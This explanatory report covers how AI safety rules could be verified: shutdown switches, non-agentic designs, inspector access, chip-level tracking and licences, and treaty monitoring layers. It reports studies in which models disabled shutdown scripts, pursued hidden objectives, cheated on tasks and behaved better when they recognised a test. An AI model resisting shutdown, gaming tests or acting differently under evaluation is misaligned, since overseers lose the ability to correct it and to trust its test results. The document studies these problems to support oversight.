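A shutdown requirement can apply to the equipment that runs a model or to the model's behaviour. For the equipment, a regulator could require a switch that stops the chips whatever the model does. An inspector can test the switch by ordering a stop, timing it and checking who has the authority to order one. The test does not show whether another copy of the model is running elsewhere.

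Developers' own rules are mostly about behaviour. Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct requires models to accept shutdown, and to fail a task rather than work around the rules, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026). Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and planned to apply a revised version from 2027. Anthropic uses its constitution, published in January 2026, to train its Claude models. Under it, Claude may disagree with people and refuse to help them, but should not lie, sabotage work or resist shutdown to get its way. Anthropic says this is because current models may have flawed values that neither people nor the models themselves know about. An inspector could confirm from training records that a company had used such a document, but not that the model had learned what the company intended.

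Training can discourage a model from accepting shutdown. Suppose a model receives a reward of 1 for finishing a task, nothing if someone stops it, and has an 80% chance of finishing. Obeying a stop command then lowers its expected reward by 0.8. A designer can remove this incentive by giving the model a reward of 0.8 for stopping. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) examines this approach and finds a weakness, which is that a system indifferent to shutdown has no reason to keep its shutdown switch working or to build one into other systems it creates. Real models do not simply maximise reward, so the calculation describes a pressure in training and does not predict how a model will behave. An inspector could still read the grading code to see whether it penalises stopping.

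Tests of whether models resist being shut down have produced mixed results. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025) gave models simple tasks and warned them that the computer would shut down before they finished. Some models disabled the shutdown script despite instructions not to interfere, in one set-up in 97% of runs. Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), of Google DeepMind, argued in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* that the models were confused about which instruction took priority. When they stated that shutdown mattered more than the task, the resistance disappeared in the models they tested. Schlatter and colleagues still found some resistance with clearer instructions, but the amount depended strongly on the wording. All these models are now more than a year old, but the sensitivity to wording is a more lasting problem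 for regulators, because a model could pass under one set of instructions and fail under another that a customer might easily write.

### Systems without goals of their own

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio proposes building AI that does not pursue goals, so that it has no motive to resist shutdown. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) describe such a system, "Scientist AI", in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. In their account, an agent needs intelligence, ways to affect the world and goals. Scientist AI would be intelligent, but it would only answer questions and would have no goals for what happens afterwards.

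The design has two parts. One generates theories that could explain the available data, and the other uses them to estimate the probability that an answer is true. It weighs every plausible theory instead of relying on the best one. For example, it would calculate the chance that an action causes harm as follows:

P(harm) = Σ P(harm if the theory is true) × P(theory is true)

Suppose a theory that is 99% likely to be true puts the chance that an action causes harm at 0.1%, while a rival theory that is 1% likely puts it at 50%. The combined estimate is about 0.6%. If the limit were 0.2%, the system would reject the action, although the more probable theory alone would allow it. Bengio and colleagues suggest using such a system as a guardrail that checks what ordinary AI agents propose to do.

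A rule based on this design could forbid storing information between questions, connecting the model to tools, and training that rewards the model for achieving results in the world. An inspector could check for all three in the training code and the system's permissions. It would be harder to tell whether a very capable predictor had developed something like goals anyway, because no accepted test can detect a goal in the weights.

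The more practical weakness is that a short program can turn a question-answering system into an agent. The program queries the system about which of several actions is most likely to achieve an aim, carries out that action and repeats. A user could add this program after an inspection, much as a soldier can file the tip off a lawful bullet. The rule would therefore have to cover the software around the model, and nobody could enforce it on models whose weights have been published.

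Bengio's design would also remove most of an AI agent's commercial value, because customers pay for agents that finish long tasks on their own. By comparison, mines lose little military value when they are built to self-destruct. Milder limits would preserve more of the agent's commercial value. A regulator could require a person's approval before an agent spends money, deletes data or contacts other systems, and an inspector could test whether the permissions block these actions when no one has approved them. As with the approval of training runs, the inspector could not tell from the logs whether anyone had thought before approving.

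### No learning after release

Developers usually fix a model's weights before release, so the model does not learn permanently from each conversation. A design requirement could make this compulsory by prohibiting a running model from changing its own weights or training code. It could also require new tests before the developer releases an altered version.

This would be the easiest of the four constraints to check, because an inspector only has to confirm that the weights have not changed. The inspector could also check whether the model's account has permission to overwrite them. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act goes further and treats even the capacity for self-modification as grounds for prohibition.

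An agent's behaviour can still change when its weights are fixed, however, because many agents save notes and programs for later use. An agent that has written itself 500 pages of advice may act very differently from the one the inspector tested, even with the same weights. The rule could limit these files or require the developer to erase them regularly, though this would make the agent somewhat less useful. The rule also would not stop a model from helping to design its successor, which is what worries supporters of a ban on recursive self-improvement.

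### Levels of access

How much an inspector can establish about any of these constraints depends on what the developer makes available.

| Access | What an inspector can establish | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | What the developer says it built and tested | Whether the documents are true and complete |
| Questioning the model | Its behaviour on the inputs tried | Rare behaviour, and behaviour that differs outside tests |
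| Weights and code | Layers, loops, permissions and some internal signals | How the developer trained it, and most of what it learned |
| Training records | Which data and rewards shaped it | Whether the records are complete, and what their effect was |

An experiment at Anthropic compared some of these levels. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue an undisclosed aim and asked four teams to discover it. Three teams had the weights and training data and succeeded. The fourth could only question the model and failed. Four teams are a small sample, and the teams knew there was something to find. The training data also contained documents that pointed to the answer, and a dishonest developer would remove such documents before an inspection.

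Developers have strong reasons to refuse the deeper levels of access, since anyone who copies the weights has the product. Mittelsteadt (2021), in *AI Verification*, offers a partial solution for military drones. Inspectors would examine only the subsystem that a rule concerns, such as the one that fires a weapon, and trace where its commands come from. If a command could come from a part they are not allowed to see, they would assume that an AI might have sent it. This approach could work for a shutdown switch or an agent's permissions, which are in ordinary software, but not for readable reasoning, which depends on the whole model.

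An inspector also has to know that the inspected model is the one in use. Mittelsteadt suggests a *cryptographic hash*, a calculation that turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint. Changing a single weight changes the fingerprint, so the inspector can record the fingerprint during the test and later compare it with the running model's. A dishonest developer could send the old fingerprint while running a different model, unless the chips produce a signed report. Without such chips, inspectors could visit servers at random. If one server in 50 ran a different model, checking 150 would give them a 95% chance of finding at least one.

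A mismatch would not always mean cheating. Companies often compress a model to make it cheaper to run, which changes the file, and one product may send requests to several models. Companies also release new versions every few months, so an inspection that takes half a year may end after customers have moved on to another model.

### Proofs for software, samples for models

With ordinary software, an inspector can sometimes get proofs as well as test results. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. One proof showed that certain test programs built from a library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size, which no number of successful tests could establish.

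No comparable proof exists for how a frontier model behaves. Unlike a memory error, "deceiving a user" or "resisting shutdown" has no exact definition. Programmers also divide software into parts with known purposes, whereas training spreads what a model learns over billions of numbers. Researchers have proved narrow properties of small networks, for example that slight changes to an image will not change the label the network gives it. For a frontier model, proofs can so far cover only the surrounding software, such as the program that cuts off an agent's access. This is a good reason to write requirements about that software where possible.

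Evidence about the model itself comes from testing a sample of its behavior. If a model resists shutdown in none of 10,000 tests, the 3/*n* rule used for mines puts the upper bound on its failure rate at 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a billion uses could produce 300,000 violations. To support a limit of one violation in a billion uses, testers would need about three billion tests without a failure. They can test a model far faster than they can test mines, but running three billion long tasks would be extremely expensive.

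Even these figures hold only if the tests resemble real use. A model that resists shutdown in 20% of tasks lasting several days could pass all 10,000 tests if the testers tried only short tasks. If the long tasks made up 1% of its use, it could still commit two million violations in a billion uses, nearly seven times the supposed maximum. OpenAI had a similar problem in 2026, when limited internal use of a model built for long tasks revealed failures that its tests before deployment had missed (*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, 2026). It paused access, built new tests from the failures and added monitoring of whole tasks before restoring limited access.

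### Models that recognise tests

*Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that, within a few months, Chinese models went from almost never recognising tests to recognising them nearly as often as American models. For example, the reasoning of DeepSeek's V4 Pro included a remark that a scenario was probably fictional.

A model's ability to recognise that it is being tested matters most if it changes the model's behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two versions of Anthropic's Claude Fable a task that they could complete by cheating, then added one line stating that the task was part of a benchmark. Fable 5.1's cheating rate fell only from 57% to 53%, but Fable 5.2's fell from 34% to 7%. An inspector who measured 7% would underestimate the rate without the line by a factor of nearly five. The result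 is tentative because it comes from a single task and a couple of days' work.

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) reports a gap in the opposite direction at OpenAI. All six models, working as agents, responded worse to warnings and restrictions in safety tests than in similar real situations. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's correct purpose or an incorrect one shifted the results substantially, in opposite directions. Some models may therefore fail because they misunderstand what the testers want.

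Tests can thus make a model look better or worse than it is, so an inspector cannot apply a standard correction. Comparing test results with records of real use, as OpenAI did, is probably the best check available. But those records contain customers' private data and do not exist until a model is released.

### What state laws require

American state laws on frontier AI so far mostly regulate what developers disclose. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Fines for a first violation reach $1 million,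 which is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company the law covers.

Illinois's law, SB 315, goes beyond disclosure. It also takes effect at the start of 2027, and from 2028 it requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers. This is the first such requirement in any state, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). None of the three laws tells developers to keep reasoning readable or to build models that accept shutdown, but if a company promises either in its framework, an auditor could ask for evidence. How much the auditor learns will depend on the access the company grants, since they cannot tell from documents alone whether a developer rewarded its model for hiding its reasoning. An employee who worked on the training might know, so California's whistleblower protections are more useful for this purpose than its publication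 rules.

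## Requirements built into chips and data centres

A developer can copy a model's weights in minutes, but only a few factories can make leading AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of these chips, and Nvidia designs more of them than any other firm. If a regulator persuaded a handful of companies to build in a feature, nearly all new leading AI chips would have it and would keep it after export. Researchers and lawmakers have mainly discussed four such features: location checks, expiring licences, limits on the connections between chips, and attestation, in which a chip issues a signed report of what it is or what software it is running.

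### Location checks

A location check measures how long a chip takes to answer a message. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key stored inside it, and the server times the reply. The signature shows which chip answered, and the owner can't reuse an old reply because the number is new each time. If the round trip takes time *t* and signals travel at speed *v*, the chip can be no farther away than:

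*d* = *v* × *t* / 2

Suppose a server in Singapore sends a message to a chip and receives a reply 5 milliseconds later. Signals travel about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre, so the chip is at most 500 km away. Over a direct radio link at the speed of light, about 300 km per millisecond, the maximum would be 750 km. Hong Kong is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds.

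A slow reply proves much less about a chip's location than a fast one, because a busy network or an indirect cable route also causes delay. An owner can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its replies, but can't use timing to make it seem nearer. Regulators would therefore need servers fairly close to the places where chips may lawfully be.

According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the accuracy of such checks at about 20 miles (32 km) at best. A check that imprecise could not distinguish a data centre in Singapore from one just across the strait in Malaysia. The check locates whatever holds the secret key, so it works only if the chip keeps that key secret. It also does not show who is using the chip, which a company in China might be renting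 over the internet.

Location checks are already in use. Nvidia introduced its Fleet Intelligence tool in 2025, which estimates chips' locations from server data and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). It covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips, about as many as a single large training run can occupy. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would expand its export compliance programmes. The company will require "neoclouds", providers that rent out AI chips, to use the tool if they are outside the United States, and it will keep visiting customers' sites after delivery, according to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). It has not given a start date or said which chips the requirement covers.

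### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would require some means of tracking advanced chips sent abroad. Under the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, the Department of Commerce would have to require, within a year of the bill becoming law, a mechanism that "enables reliable verification" of whether anyone had illegally diverted a chip (quoted in Rehman 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*).

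That mechanism could be software, hardware, firmware (the low-level software that controls a chip) or periodic audits at the buyer's site. The Act would impose a design requirement only if the department chose a mechanism inside the chip. The Act would also apply only "to the maximum extent practicable", a phrase that gives the government nearly as much discretion as the mine protocol gives armies with "to the extent feasible". Rehman, a blogger who disclaims legal experience, objects that periodic audits need not be random or at short notice, so an owner could hide the evidence before the auditors came.

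On December 4, 2026, the bill was close to becoming law. House and Senate leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. On December 3, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Politico called his endorsement significant, as quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Two companion bills would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict exports of the machines that make advanced chips. At a Senate hearing that day, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged that smugglers are getting computers with its chips into China.

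### Expiring licences

A chip with an expiring licence stops or slows down unless someone keeps renewing the licence. The manufacturer gives each chip an identity number, a counter and a *public key*, which can check a signature but not create one. The licensing body writes a message that names the chip and grants it a number of hours or operations, then signs the message with the matching private key. The chip checks the signature and counts down as it works. At zero, it stops until the owner supplies a new licence. The owner can load the licence from a storage drive, so the chip does not have to be online.

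Licence length determines how much computing a smuggler can get from stolen chips. If a smuggler steals 1,000 chips whose 90-day licences run out on different dates, the chips have 45 days left on average, or 1.08 million chip-hours in total. That is 50% more than a training run of 10²⁴ operations takes on typical chips from 2023. With one-week licences, the smuggler gets 84,000 chip-hours, or about 12% of such a run.

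Short licences also make lawful work less reliable. If renewal failed for one chip in 10,000 each week, a cluster of 100,000 chips would lose about ten chips a week, and a training run usually has to pause when a chip stops working.

The closest equivalent among weapons to a chip with an expiring licence is the self-deactivating mine. Both stop working if nobody acts, so the rule still works when the people responsible have left or lost interest. But an army has little use for a mine months after a battle, and nobody goes back to replace its battery. A chip's owner wants it to keep running and has years to tamper with it in their own building, with any tools they need. A battery also runs down through chemistry, while a licence depends on a counter and a secret key that a determined owner can attack.

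Expiring licences for AI chips are still only a proposal, but Intel has used the basic technique to sell server processors with extra functions that customers unlock by buying a licence. Someone who defeats Intel's lock only saves some money, whereas a government that defeated the lock on AI chips could train a forbidden model, so the protection would have to withstand much more capable attackers.

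### Limits on connections between chips

Engineers train a large model by dividing the work among thousands of chips, which then combine their results. Suppose a model has 100 billion weights and each step of training produces a two-byte correction for every weight. With a common method of combining the corrections, each group of chips sends about 400 gigabytes per step. At 100 gigabytes a second this takes 4 seconds, but at 1 gigabyte a second it takes nearly 7 minutes. If the calculations for each step take 10 seconds, the chips with the slow connection spend 98% of their time waiting. The slow connection would barely delay answers to users' questions, because the text going in and out amounts to a few kilobytes.

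A manufacturer could let chips exchange data quickly within a fixed group but only slowly with chips outside it. The group must be large enough to hold the models that customers want to run. A model with a trillion weights of two bytes each fills 25 chips that have 80 gigabytes of memory each, so a group of 32 could run it. Training such a model would take many groups, and the slow connections between them would hinder the training.

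Better methods of distributed training weaken this limit. If the groups combine their results only once every hundred steps, the wait on the slow connection averages 4 seconds per step, the same as on the fast one. The model usually learns a little less from each step, but a developer with no other way to train it might accept that.

Fixed groups exist only as a proposal, but the United States has already tried a related limit. Its export rules of October 2022 covered chips that combined high processing power with connections of at least 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia responded with the A800, a version of its A100 chip with connections that ran at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 600, and later with the similar H800. In October 2023 the Department of Commerce dropped the connection criterion and restricted both chips by their processing power, but by then Chinese companies had bought many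 of them. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, using about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, more than three times the cap in MIRI's draft treaty. This is strong evidence that the threshold was too lenient, but weaker evidence against fixed groups, because the H800's slower connections were inside a server, and a limit on connections between groups would be harder to work around.

### Attestation

When a chip with attestation starts up, a small program that the owner cannot change calculates a fingerprint of the software about to run. The chip signs the fingerprint together with a random number from the inspector, who then checks the fingerprint against a list of approved software. Because the report comes from the chip, it is harder for a developer to run an unapproved model and report the fingerprint of an approved one.

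Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool uses cryptography to check that a chip is genuine and unaltered. According to Voltgrid News, this attestation works only on Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, not older ones. It does not show which model a chip trained or how many operations the training took. Showing that would require approved software to log every job, and a way to prevent the chip's owner from disguising one job as another.

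*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists one unsolved problem as confirming that a finished chip matches its published design. A factory could add a hidden circuit that signs false reports, so inspectors would have to scan sample chips and compare billions of components with the design.

### Older chips and tampering

These features don't help with chips sold without them, unless an update or an added device can supply what is missing. Suppose the world's AI computing power doubles every year and no chip wears out. Chips sold before the requirement would still provide a quarter of the total after two years and about 6% after four. Even a small share can matter, because a million chips from 2023 could carry out 10²⁴ operations in about 43 minutes. A treaty with a cap that low would have to require that old chips be registered and monitored, or pay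 to replace them. Old plastic mines posed the same problem under Amended Protocol II, but an army can fix a mine by gluing a steel washer to it, while a chip without a secure place to store a key has no such simple repair.

The other general weakness is that the owner has physical control of the chips. An attacker can buy several, damage some while learning how they work, and use what they learn to tamper with thousands more. Manufacturers can make tampering slow, expensive and visible, and inspectors can then look for signs of it. It is unknown how well these protections would hold up against a government's laboratories. Built-in features therefore need occasional inspections, but much less often than would be necessary without them.

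### Objections from chip makers and governments

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the Chip Security Act in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him in technical discussions that of course the company could do the tracking, though never in writing (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Its decision on November 30 to require Fleet Intelligence abroad supports Foster's account, at least for customers who cooperate. Reliably tracking customers who don't cooperate is much harder, and it is still fair to call that "untested".

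Honest customers would also bear some of the burden. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at an American reseller with a base in Malaysia, told Martin that under new American licensing rules for exports to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, customers who had already passed background checks now faced "an entirely new layer of compliance". He was not referring to tracking itself, and said the company would gladly adopt Fleet Intelligence if it helped customers get approval.

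Governments that import chips worry about who controls the features built into them. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in its H20 chip, including remote shutdown. Nvidia denied that its chips had any such function, and its security chief argued that building one in would give hackers a permanent vulnerability to exploit. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports that China also objected to the Chip Security Act and its two companion bills.

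Nvidia's security argument is strongest against expiring licences, because someone who stole the private key could license smuggled chips, and someone who blocked renewals could stop lawful chips from working. The argument is much weaker against a location check that can only report. Baker and colleagues recommend that any tool that can also enforce a rule should act only if several parties approve. For licences, if the United States and China must both sign each renewal, either can shut down the other's data centres, but if one signature is enough, either can license its own violations. Requiring approval from any three of five states would avoid both problems, provided the United States and China trusted the other three.

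### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues, most of whom work at the research organisation RAND, examined how such devices could be combined with other kinds of monitoring. They reviewed the literature, interviewed 18 experts and added their own analysis. They considered only large-scale computing, meaning thousands of AI chips running for several months, and assumed that a state may be determined to hide its violations.

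An inspector then has to confirm that the computing a state declares is what the state says it is and follows the rules, and that the state has not left out any computing, either in known data centres or at hidden ones. Baker and colleagues describe six "layers", each of which could in principle be used for both checks.

| Layer | How it works | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips log what they do for confidential analysis | Smallest margin of error | Requires trust in suppliers; insecure chips may need replacing |
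| Network taps | Devices record data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | Could be added to existing chips | Strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analogue sensors | Power meters and similar instruments show whether declared jobs add up to the total | Could be added to existing chips | Needs separate trusted computers for analysis |
| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations through a protected channel | Almost ready to use | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
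| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Simple, with precedents | Staff may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Agencies gather evidence themselves | Needs no permission | Other states cannot easily check it |

The layers compensate for one another's weaknesses. A state that distrusts the chip's manufacturer can rely on a network tap that both sides have examined. Neither the chip nor the tap reveals a data centre that inspectors don't know about, but an employee or a spy might.

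The protection that six layers give depends on whether they fail independently, as with the two mechanisms in a mine. If each layer independently caught half of all violations, all six would miss only one in 64. But a small, loyal team could defeat both whistleblower programmes and interviews, and perhaps the spies too. Network taps and analogue sensors both need a trusted place to analyse their data. If the three layers that depend on people succeeded or failed together, and so did the two external devices, the six layers would in effect be three and would miss one violation in eight. Baker and colleagues call the layers "largely" independent, which seems optimistic for those that depend on people.

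The first three layers also need a great deal of research. Baker and colleagues expect that determined states could get around them until that research is done, and do not promise a date by which the layers could be trusted. Engineers have to design and build the taps, sensors and tamper-proof enclosures, and researchers need better ways to predict how much power a given job should use and to recognise code written to fool inspectors. Scher and Thiergart had expected most such methods to need years of development. Pilot projects and deliberate attempts to break the devices would test that estimate. The whistleblower programmes and interviews, however, could begin with little preparation.

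Repeating a job exactly is difficult because chips round their results, so the order in which they add numbers can change the answer. With three significant digits, for example, (1,000 + 4) + 4 gives 1,000, because each 4 disappears in rounding, while 1,000 + (4 + 4) gives 1,010. Thousands of chips working in parallel may not add in the same order twice. An inspector who repeats a job must therefore either control the order or allow small differences, and a cheater could try to hide changes within that allowance.

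### Secrecy and the cost of better monitoring

Nuclear inspectors can often rely on a physical measurement. Under the INF Treaty, they used neutron detectors to distinguish the banned SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) argue in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that no comparable measurement can yet show whether an AI system will cause harm. Physical measurements such as power readings and chip counts show how much computing took place, but not what it produced. To learn that, inspectors need closer access to the code, data and weights that developers and armies most want to protect.

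Even limited data can reveal secrets. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) considers an agreement between the United States and China to declare every training run above a certain size. Successive attestation reports might show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and records of broken chips might show how reliable a country's computing is. Combined with satellite images and job advertisements, these could reveal when a new model is due. An adversary can also store the data and analyse it years later with better AI.

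Daley argues that improving one part of verification can make another part worse. If better analysis lets a monitor learn more from the same data, the inspected state will hand over less. This increases doubt about whether the state is complying, which domestic opponents of the agreement use to demand stricter checks. Stricter checks require more access, which makes the inspected state more afraid of spying.

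False alarms could add to this cycle. Suppose a country carries out 200 lawful training runs a year and commits one violation a decade, and the monitoring system wrongly flags 1% of lawful runs and catches 95% of violations. The system would raise about two false alarms a year, and only about one alarm in 22 would be genuine. Nearly every follow-up visit would expose an innocent laboratory. Making the system sensitive enough to catch 99% of violations could make this worse, because it would probably raise more false alarms too.

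The history of nuclear test bans gives Daley's argument some support. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven, but neither number was based on seismology. They ended up banning only the tests they could monitor without inspectors. Better seismology later helped make a comprehensive test ban treaty possible, which suggests that technical progress does not always contribute to the cycle. But when the US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, opponents still argued that nobody could verify it.

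Daley's main remedy is "filterability", which means designing the monitoring so that it passes on the answer about compliance and as little else as possible. The inspected state could check what the equipment had collected, kept and disclosed. For example, a sealed device might add up a data centre's logs and report only whether the total was below the cap. Cryptographers can prove such a statement without revealing the figures behind it, though the proof is reliable only if the logs are. Daley cites recent work that measured and reduced information leakage in six limited verification tasks, but notes that this does not show the approach would work against a hostile government.

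Daley also proposes that American and Chinese experts test equipment together, using agreed assumptions about how someone might cheat, before their governments take fixed positions. Seismologists did this for nuclear tests, but it took them two decades.

Detection also needs to be fast while an agreement is in force. Daley warns that monitors who detect a forbidden training run only after someone has copied the finished model provide information rather than a warning. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows an accused state to delay inspectors for 108 hours. With the same delay, inspectors could arrive a day and a half after 10,000 chips from 2023 had finished a run of 10²⁴ operations, so the chips would have to report during the run.
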